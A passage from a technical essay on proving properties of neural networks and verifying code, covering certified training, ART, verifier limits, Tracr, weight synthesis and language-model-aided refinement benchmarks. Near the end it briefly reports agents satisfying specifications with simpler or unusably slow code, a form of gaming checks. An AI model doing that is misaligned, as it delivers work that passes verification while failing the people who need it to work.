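| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 57.2 / 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 41.9 / 28.4 |

Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy, but the robustness of the resulting networks can rarely be proved. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, De Palma's adversarially trained network withstood a strong attack on 73% of test images, yet the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images he checked. Certified training still achieves little on larger pictures. De Palma's best method reached 14.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

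The mixed loss improves results by giving up part of the guarantee during training. Suppose the worst input the attack finds has a loss of 0.1, the true worst-case loss is 0.5 and the interval bound is 4. With α = 0.01, the mixed loss is 0.139, which is below the true worst case, so a low mixed loss no longer guarantees a low worst-case loss. The developer relies on a verifier after training instead. As Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, accuracy on unchanged images kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

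Even these figures are probably too high. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and his co-authors tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images, every method did worse. They also found that progress on larger pixel changes has stalled. In the table, too, the newest methods are within about half a point of interval bounds alone at 8/255.

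Certified accuracy also combines two kinds of evidence. Each certified test image has a proof that covers every permitted change to it. For images outside the test set, certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate of how often such a proof would succeed, so guaranteeing the result for a new image requires running the verifier again.

### ART

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, train networks on properties that cover large regions of the input space, and describe the results as correct by construction. Their worked example is a network that decides whether a car should report or ignore a nearby object. Its inputs are the object's speed of approach v and its direction θ, and it picks the action with the higher score. At the start, the network is:

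```
q₁ = relu(v + 0.5θ)        report = q₁ − q₂
q₂ = relu(v − θ)           ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂
```

The property is that the network must not ignore an object in front of the car unless the object is moving away. In numbers, "report" must have the higher score whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. The starting network violates this at v = 4 and θ = 1, where "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25.

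Interval bounds put "report" between −4.25 and 6.25, and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst case, "ignore" would lead by 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. ART uses this lead, divided by √2 to make it a geometric distance, as its correctness loss. A second loss measures accuracy on labelled examples in the ordinary way. Each round of training then has three stages:

1. Calculate both losses. If the correctness loss is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
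2. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
3. Take the input regions with the highest correctness losses and split each in half.

Splitting makes the correctness loss more realistic. Halving both input ranges in the example gives four regions, and the largest possible lead for "ignore" in any of them is 9.125. The extra 2.75 in the original figure came from loose bounds, so a gradient step based on it would partly have corrected an error the network didn't make. Training on the example reached a correctness loss of zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions. The regions together cover every permitted input, so the property then holds for all of them. (A tie also has zero loss, so strictly speaking the proof shows only that "report" never scores lower.)

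Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using tighter bounds than intervals provide. Of these, 36 were known to violate at least one of their safety properties. The original training data was not public, so they sampled 10,000 inputs and labeled them with the original networks' outputs. Every network that ART produced provably satisfied its properties, and training took 69 seconds on average. The new networks agreed with the old ones on about 96% of test inputs. For the 36 faulty networks, some of the disagreement may be an improvement, because the old outputs could be unsafe.

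Without splitting, the success rate fell to 94% for the faulty networks and 89% for the others. Lin and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of training on counterexamples a verifier had found, using eight of the networks. They stopped after 20 passes through the data, when the results were no longer improving. Most of the eight networks still violated their properties.

A harder test used a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and had 500 properties to satisfy. ART proved 481 of them, compared with 328 for an earlier network, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%. The correctness loss never reached zero, so ART should not have returned a network under the rule in stage 1. The researchers instead ended the run after 100 passes and counted how many properties had been proved.

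Whether ART's networks count as "correct by construction" depends on which part of the refinement standard one applies. If ART stops by its own rule, the network satisfies the property and needs no separate proof. If ART can't find such a network, it keeps running, which is a harmless failure, as with an infeasible specification in the refinement calculus.

ART's gradient steps, however, do not meet the standard of stepwise refinement, because a step does not have to preserve anything. If the correctness loss reaches zero while the accuracy loss is still too high, training continues, and the next step may break the property again. There is also no variant to show that training will end. ART is a search with a proof as its stopping condition, and the proof covers only the final weights and the properties the developer wrote down. For ACAS Xu, those properties were not enough to prevent collisions.

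### How large a network a verifier can handle

All of these methods depend on verification, which has improved greatly on small networks. The ACAS Xu properties give 186 property-network pairs. When researchers first worked on them, some took days and others never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 pairs with a limit of about two minutes per pair. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

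An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million, and the questions about it covered changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. The language model in Nadaf's fine-tuning experiments has 14 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the classifier.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. One set of image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, and the best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions about them. The networks from certified training have far more inputs. Kaulen ran a leading verifier on 60,000 questions about six of them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and it failed to answer 2,994. Kaulen then chose 60 questions of varying difficulty for the competition, and the best tool answered 38.

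Architecture also affects whether verification is feasible. Language models are transformers, and the competition's set of transformer image classifiers contained two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible.

Another set of verification problems, close to the clause in Claude's constitution about denying being an AI, uses a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For a given question, the researchers generated rephrasings, converted them too, and drew the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. Such a classifier could act as a filter, so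 that ordinary code answers the question truthfully before a larger model sees it. But the proof covers only points in a box, and a new way of asking may fall outside every box. The filter also cannot tell whether the user is only playing a game.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the winning tool had one incorrect result or missing counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, had none. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may come out differently when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

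### Checking every update

A developer who wants a guarantee after every step can run the verifier inside the training loop:

```
candidate := θ − η · gradient
if the verifier proves the property for candidate → θ := candidate
otherwise                                         → try a smaller step
```

If the starting weights satisfy the property, so do the weights after every step. The proof is a simple induction, and it works even with loose bounds, because these can only cause the loop to reject acceptable updates.

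In the first network above, suppose y must stay at or below 2.5 and training proposes raising the weight 3 to 3.6. Interval bounds can't prove the property for 3.6, so the loop rejects the update. The loop must then try a smaller step, because a gradient calculated from all the examples would propose 3.6 again every time. Halving the step gives 3.3, which limits y to 2.3, so the loop accepts it. Alternatively, the developer can project the update by moving the weight to the nearest acceptable value, here 3.5. Projection works well when the acceptable weights have a simple description, but nobody has such a description for most properties of a large network.

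The same loop can prevent the loss of correct answers. In the two-example classifier from the previous section, the first full step made the network classify B correctly but A incorrectly. Suppose the loop rejects any step that loses a correct answer and halves the learning rate until a step passes. The first step passes at a rate of 0.25, with A still right and B still wrong. The second passes at 0.125, after which both answers are right, and no later step can lose either. On those two examples, this is correctness enhancement in the sense of Benabdelali and colleagues. The check only requires running the network on the examples, so it protects no other inputs.

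Checking a property over a whole region takes much more computation. If each proof takes one second, 100,000 training steps need about 28 hours of verification. If each proof takes the competition's full two-minute limit for ACAS Xu, verification could take more than four months. Interval bounds are faster to compute, but a developer who uses them will reject more good updates.

Unlike refinement, checked training has to start with a program that already satisfies the specification. Such a program may be easy to find. For example, a network that always advises a left turn satisfies property 3 of ACAS Xu, because it never reports "clear of conflict". If property 3 were the whole specification, development would be finished before training began. Training is meant to improve what the property leaves out, such as whether the advice is sensible, and there is still no proof of those improvements.

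### Bounding every reachable parameter

A developer can calculate bounds on all the parameters that training could produce, instead of checking each update as it happens. Researchers have used this approach to bound how much harm someone could do by tampering with training data.

The earlier one-parameter function f(x) = θx is enough to show how it works. As before, training starts at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.05, and the only example has input 2. This time its target t is uncertain and could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5. The training step for the squared error is

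```
θ_new  =  θ − 0.05 · 4(2θ − t)  =  0.6θ + 0.2t
```

After one step, θ lies between 1.7 and 1.9, and after two, between 2.12 and 2.44. The upper limit keeps rising but never exceeds 3.25, because 0.6 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 3.25. Similarly, θ never falls below 1. So "θ is between 1 and 3.25" is an invariant of training in exactly the sense that the refinement calculus uses for loops. The developer can use it to prove, before training starts, that for inputs from 0 to 2 the output will never exceed 6.5, whatever the target is and however long training runs.

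The calculation worked because the step simplifies to a formula in which θ appears once. Interval arithmetic on the original formula, θ − 0.05 · 4(2θ − t), treats the two appearances of θ as independent, as it did with relu(x) − relu(x). Each step then multiplies the width of the range by 1.4 and adds 0.2. After 20 steps the range is more than 400 wide, although the true range is never wider than 0.5.

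A deep network has no such simple formula. Its gradient multiplies weights from different layers, and multiplying two ranges tends to produce a wider one. The most promising cases are therefore short training runs, or runs that adjust only a few parameters. Where the method works, it comes closer than any other in this section to a proof about training itself, because its result follows from the weight-update rule rather than from inspecting the weights afterwards.

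### Constraints that hold for any weights

Some requirements can be met by design. If y must be at most 2.5, a developer can put one line of ordinary code after the network:

```
y := network(x) ;   y := min(y, 2.5)
```

The refinement calculus can derive this program:

```
     y:[true, y ≤ 2.5]
⊑    y:[true, true] ;   y:[true, y ≤ 2.5]
⊑    y:[true, true] ;   y := min(y, 2.5)
⊑    y := network(x) ;  y := min(y, 2.5)
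```

The specification y:[true, true] requires only that the program finish with some value of y, which every feed-forward network does, whatever its weights. By monotonicity, a developer can replace the network after each training step and the whole program still meets its own specification. This is real stepwise refinement with a trained component inside it, but the trained weights contribute nothing to the proof, since random weights would also satisfy y:[true, true].

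Developers usually build such constraints into the last layer so that the network trains with them in place. Using min for this can make the gradient zero. If the network produces 4, for example, min reduces the output to 2.5, and a small change in the weights doesn't affect it. A smooth function avoids this problem. To meet the requirement 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, the last layer can compute 5 + 5s, where s is a smooth function whose value always lies between 0 and 1. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, ordinary code can remove "clear of conflict" from the options whenever the five measurements fall in the property's ranges.

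Constraints can also apply to the rest of the network. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower the output, because both addition and relu preserve order. A developer can keep the weights from being negative by resetting negative ones to zero after each step, or by writing each weight as e to the power u and training u instead. The second method needs no check during training, because e to the power u is positive for every value of u.

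A more ambitious design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, whatever the weights are. If each pixel changes by at most 8/255, the right category's score can fall by at most 8/255 and a rival's can rise by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 guarantees that the answer stays the same. Proving this for an image takes one run of the network and a subtraction to find the lead.

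In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a network of this kind, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255. That is more than four points better than any method in the earlier table, with similar accuracy on unchanged images. But SortNet reaches only 56.9% with changes of 2/255, about nine points below the best result, and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, about ten points below the best. Fixing a restriction on the architecture means that proofs take little computation, but it also rules out some networks that would do better.

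All these designs need a constraint that the developer can state in terms of the network's own numbers. No last layer can enforce "answer yes if there is a pedestrian", because the layer would have to detect pedestrians itself to correct a wrong answer, and that is the problem the network is meant to solve.

### Verified training software

Two further results do not give guarantees about trained networks, although they can appear to. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, proved a training program correct. They wrote their system, Certigrad, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

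A small example from their paper shows how a proof exposes a bug. A programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). To prove this correct, Lean applies the rules for derivatives until the remaining obligation is

```
1/(1 + eˣ)   =   eˣ/(1 + eˣ)
```

This is false for almost every x, so the proof can't be completed. The right-hand side is also the formula the programmer should have written. As in Morgan's calculus, the failed obligation shows where the error is.

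The main theorem about Certigrad is that the gradients it calculates are unbiased, meaning that their average over a model's random choices equals the true gradient of the loss. In the proof, Selsam and colleagues took standard facts about real numbers and derivatives as axioms, and a single false axiom would make it possible to prove anything. For speed, they also multiplied matrices with an existing library that they didn't prove correct. Certigrad trained a model on handwritten digits about as well as the widely used system TensorFlow.

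This guarantee is valuable because a wrong gradient is hard to distinguish from bad data or a poor choice of model. But the specification only requires the gradient to be calculated correctly, not anything about the resulting network. In the two-example classifier, the step that changed the answer for A from right to wrong used a correct gradient.

### Conserved quantities

The other result is about invariants that training has without anyone adding them. Consider again the earlier network with two weights, h = relu(w₁ · x) and y = w₂ · h. While w₁ and x are positive, the output is w₁w₂x. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by x. Then the gradient is g·w₂ for the first weight and g·w₁ for the second. If training moves the weights continuously against the gradient, which mathematicians call gradient flow, the squares of the two weights change at the same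 rate:

```
rate of change of w₁²   =   −2·g·w₁·w₂   =   rate of change of w₂²
```

The difference w₁² − w₂² therefore never changes, whatever the examples and loss. Larger ReLU networks have a similar conserved quantity for each hidden neuron.

Actual training steps have a finite size, so they conserve the difference only approximately. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²g². In the earlier example, a step moved the weights from (4, 2) to (4.1, 2.2), which reduced the difference from 12 to 11.97.

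The invariant of the array search helped prove the postcondition, but this one implies very little about the output. The requirement was that y be at most 10 for inputs up to 1. The weights (4, 2) and (√21, 3) both have a difference of squares of 12, but the first pair has a largest output of 8, which satisfies the requirement, and the second has a largest output of 13.7, which violates it.

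## Deriving weights or code instead of searching for weights

The methods in the previous section add proofs to gradient descent. Some researchers instead derive a network's weights from a program or a specification, without gradient descent. Their results show that a neural network can have a derivation, at least for some tasks.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match what a transformer's layers can do. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a piece of its input), and every layer adds its results to those lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately.

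This RASP program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns the first line into an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. The layer writes 1 into a number reserved for is_x if the token is x, and 0 otherwise. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages is_x over the selection. Together they become one attention head. For the input "xacx", the network calculates:

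| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/2 |

The head gives each position attention in proportion to e raised to that position's score. With Tracr's default settings, selected positions score 100, a marker at the start of the input scores 50, and all other positions score 0. At position 1, the two selected positions each get almost exactly half the attention, and the marker gets about 10⁻²². So the network matches the program except for a tiny numerical error.

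Tracr can recover a count from an attention head's average. To count w tokens, it makes the head select them plus the start marker, and gives the marker the value 1 and everything else the value 0. The average is then 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1 to get w. If the average is 1/4, for example, the count is 3.

The compiled network for "xacx" has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Each variable has its own part of this list, and layers that calculate other variables don't write there, so every layer has something like a frame. Tracr also translates each operation independently. The hidden values of a trained network lack these properties.

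Lindner and colleagues also tested what happens to these properties under gradient descent. They trained a single matrix to compress the lists into fewer numbers, keeping all other weights fixed and penalizing any change in a layer's output. The program above needed only 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The compiled version had stored each token's target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, which training seems to have replaced with a single number. A proof that relied on the original encoding would no longer apply.

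Tracr is limited to a finite list of possible tokens and a maximum input length. RASP produces definite outputs rather than probabilities, as a language model does. Attention patterns generally can't be combined with "or", because adding the scores of two patterns gives 2 where both select a token and 1 where only one does, and the head then ignores the tokens that score 1. Lindner and colleagues mention a more powerful design by Giannou and co-authors that can carry out any computation, but it is purely theoretical.

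A better compiler could remove some of these limits, but it would still need a program to compile. Nobody has a program for recognising pedestrians, and a program for counting letters can be run directly, without compiling it into a network. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. They propose compiled networks mainly as test cases for tools meant to explain how networks work, since the right explanation is known in advance.

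### Solving for the weights

A developer can also start from required properties instead of an algorithm. Singh, Vasic and Khurshid (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks Using Logical Specs*, look for weights W and biases B that satisfy

```
for every input i:   network(W, B, i) = specification(i)
```

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, proposes weights. A verifier then looks for an input on which the network and the specification differ. Any such input becomes a constraint on every later proposal.

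One of their building blocks is a neuron that outputs 1 if at most one of its inputs is 1. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. For three inputs, the search could go like this:

| Proposed weights | Bias | Counterexample | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
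| −1, −1, −1 | 2 | none | – | – |

Like training, this is a search for weights, but it has two features of a refinement loop. Every later proposal must get the recorded counterexamples right, and the loop has a variant, the number of input combinations not yet recorded, which falls each time a proposal fails. Three yes-or-no inputs have only eight combinations, so the loop must end. If the chosen network shape is too small, the solver reports that no solution exists, and the search moves on to a larger shape.

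Singh and colleagues used this method for gates with up to ten inputs. They spotted patterns in the weights, designed larger gates by hand and verified those too. They then combined the gates into networks that recognise properties of relations, such as reflexivity. A relation is reflexive if every object is related to itself. A relation on three objects has nine entries, each 0 or 1, and one neuron can check for reflexivity with a weight of 1 on the three entries that pair an object with itself, a weight of 0 on the rest and a bias of −2. The total is above zero only if all three entries are 1.

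The evaluation covered 17 properties of this kind. With ten objects, a network has 100 inputs and so 2^100 possible cases, and the team used a solver to prove the networks correct for all of them. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on the same properties did well on ordinary test sets but much worse over the whole input space.

For these tasks, deriving weights to meet a complete specification worked better than training on examples. But the specification was already a logical formula that a computer could evaluate. Singh and colleagues expect synthesis to complement training, not replace it. They suggest using synthesised networks as starting points for training larger models that keep certain basic properties, though ordinary training steps alone wouldn't preserve those properties.

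### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and try to recover a program from existing weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempts this for compiled networks, which are known to have a short program. A trained network may have no such program, and even a convincing explanation of the network may describe a slightly different function. Lindner and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition, where replacing some components with idealised versions could improve performance. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it also means that the network it describes doesn't give the same answers as the trained one.

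An imperfect explanation of a network can still support a proof about its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. It also lists later work in the same framework by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al.

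A simplified network shows how an explanation shortens a proof. Suppose the network gives each number t attention in proportion to e^(ct), and the score of an answer is the total attention on all copies of that number. If the largest number is m, its score is at least e^(cm). Any smaller number occurs at most K − 1 times, so its score is at most (K − 1)·e^(c(m−1)). The network is therefore right on every input if

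```
e^c  >  K − 1
```

Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. With the explanation, one comparison replaces a test run on each input.

Trained weights are less regular. Suppose c is 2, but each exponent is off by up to 0.5 in either direction, with no pattern. When m − 1 is among the numbers, the worst case is e^(2−1), or about 2.7, which isn't above 3, so the proof fails. The proof still works when m − 1 is absent, because the next number is then at least two smaller than m and e^(4−1) is about 20. Those inputs make up 93.9% of the total, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.9%. A longer proof that counts the copies of m − 1 fails only when there are three of them, which happens for 252 of the 16.8 million inputs, though the network may well be right on those too.

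Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same relationship in trained networks, where more understanding allowed shorter proofs. But they used transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, on a toy task, and they could not shorten one part of the proof much. The main obstacle was errors without structure, like the 0.5 above, which compound when a proof must assume the worst case for each. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, but those would not be the kind of proof that refinement needs.

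As with a verifier's proofs, any further training means recalculating the bound, even if the explanation still holds.

### Language models that apply refinement laws

A language model can do much of the developer's work in refining ordinary code. *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called LLM4PR. *Automated program refinement* (2025) describes the same team's later system, Refine4LLM. A person still has to supply the initial formal specification.

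*The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) explains the procedure:

1. The language model chooses a refinement law that suits the current specification and writes the code for it.
2. Ordinary software works out the proof obligation for that step.
3. Automated provers try to prove it.
4. If they fail, the model tries again, with a counterexample if there is one. After repeated failures, the system goes back to the previous refinement step and asks for a different law.

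The documentation for *Refine4LLM* lists GPT-4 models for the proposals, and the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) with four automated provers for the proofs.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the need for this with square roots. GPT-4 wrote a program that keeps two numbers, low and high, with the root of N between them, and narrows the gap. It started with low at 0 and high at N. If the invariant is low² ≤ N ≤ high², the law for assignments gives the obligation

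```
N ≥ 0   ⇒   0 ≤ N  ∧  N ≤ N²
```

This is false for N = 0.5, because N² is only 0.25. Starting with high at N + 1/4 works, because (N + 1/4)² − N equals (N − 1/4)², which is never negative.

When the researchers told GPT-4 that its upper bound was wrong for N below 1, it wrote a different program, which failed on the input 5 because rounding made x stop changing before the loop's exit condition held. The music players froze for the same reason, and a loop variant would have exposed the fault in both cases.

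Cai and colleagues report that Refine4LLM produced more robust code than earlier systems and reduced the time needed for refinement and verification. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies the idea to hardware design.

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues give the language model a smaller part. The developer chooses the laws, and the model writes only the assignments and method calls at the ends of the derivation. Each request includes a precondition, a postcondition and a frame (the list of variables the code may change), which together make up a specification statement. The best of four models, Claude, gave correct code for 46 of 57 specifications. The 11 failures would matter little in practice, because a verifier checks each refinement separately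 and the developer can ask the model again.

### Verified code in 2026

Most recent systems prove a finished program correct instead of deriving it law by law, but they also rely on a language model to propose and a verifier to check. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems, each with a specification, a correct program and a proof. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved every program in the benchmark correct.

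Another benchmark, VERINA, has 189 smaller tasks. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) settled all of them, sometimes by proving a statement false. *P³* (2026) gave agents only the specifications and required them to write both the code and the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set the same task for whole repositories, averaging 63 specifications each.

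| Source | Given | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, May | Specification and code | Proof in one attempt | 13.8% of problems |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October | Specification and code | Proof, with repeated checks | 100% of problems |
| Ganguly and colleagues, October | Statement about a program | Proof or refutation | 100% of VERINA |
| *P³*, August | Specification | Code and proof | 72.0% of VERINA, with Gemini 3 Pro |
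| Ye and colleagues, August | Specifications for a repository | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 repositories |

The jump from 13.8% to 100% has more than one cause. The later test used a newer model and a different proof language, and its agents could run the checker without limit. Xie and colleagues measured the effect of feedback separately, using the same model on 200 problems. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of the programs correct with ten independent attempts per problem, and 48.5% with up to ten rounds of revision based on the verifier's error messages. *Eureka* (2026) reports a similar pattern on VERINA, where general-purpose models proved at most 19.6% in 128 attempts, while all the agent systems that revised their work using a checker's feedback proved at least 84.7%.

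A machine can now do the copying and checking that Back and von Wright complained of, and much of the invention that these proofs need. For example, one VeriContest program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from the end of one variable to the end of another. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found the invariant that continuing from any of these pairs gives 321. The benchmark's own proof uses essentially the same invariant, but the agent never saw that proof. The median cost of a proof was $1.20.

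In a harder test, Ganguly and colleagues generated new statements about translated Rust programs and proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since the researchers deliberately requested some false ones.

In the repositories of Ye and colleagues, agents sometimes made their task easier by writing simpler code that met the same specifications. On harder repositories, rewriting one function broke proofs elsewhere. In the refinement calculus, monotonicity prevents this, and each proof depends only on the specifications of the other parts. The agents tended to prove specifications one by one instead of building up shared lemmas.

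### What makes a step checkable

The weights of the language models in these systems were found by gradient descent, not derived, and the models' proposals are often wrong. The accepted programs are still correct, provided the checker and any translation between languages are sound, because the proof doesn't depend on where a proposal came from.

This rules out two simple explanations of why training has no derivation. It can't be that training searches, because these systems search as well. Nor can it be that a neural network makes the choices. The difference is in what each step proposes. Compare:

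```
set high to N + 1/4
add 0.003 to weight 4,017
```

The first proposal is meant to make N ≤ high² true, and a prover can check this with a line of algebra, without looking at the rest of the program. The second proposal changes a weight and has no purpose of its own. The change may affect the output for every input, so the only available proof obligation concerns the whole network. A developer could let a language model propose weight changes and check each one, but this would be the checked training loop from the previous section, and verification would take just as much work.

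The solver used by Singh and colleagues also proposed bare lists of weights, yet their method ended in a proof because each gate was small enough to verify as a whole. Meaningful steps are therefore not necessary for a proof, but they keep the proof obligations small as the program grows. Tracr's networks have the same benefit because each component implements a line of the program.

### When nobody can write the specification

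Deriving weights or code requires a specification, and language models are worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from an English description for 97.5% of problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. It produced a correct specification, program and proof together for 6.8%. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) also identifies specification quality as a bottleneck.

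Results are better when the description is already close to a specification. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports 80.0% success on descriptions that name the functions, data and branches, compared with 58.7% and 44.5% on two sets of ordinary programming problems. A program counted as a success only if it passed the verifier and matched the original requirements.

The extra condition matters because a verifier will accept a specification that requires nothing. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,936 generated specifications for Java programs, all accepted by a verifier, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. Specifications can also omit a requirement that seems too obvious to state. The tasks in *P³* set no time limits, so agents could satisfy some of them with programs too slow to use.

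Experts make such mistakes too. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent. An early version of the specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues found this and 59 other incomplete postconditions by testing them on deliberately wrong answers. They could do that because they knew which answers were wrong and could correct a postcondition once they saw the mistake.

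The same systems could extract paper identifiers from links, a task from *Compile by Training*. A language model can propose the loop and a prover can check it, so the developer gets a verified program without training an adapter.

A language model could propose a formula about pixels as the specification for recognising pedestrians, and a prover could show that a program satisfies it. But nobody could prove that the formula means "there is a pedestrian in front of the car". The developer could only test the formula on labelled images, which would give the same kind of evidence developers already have for a trained network.
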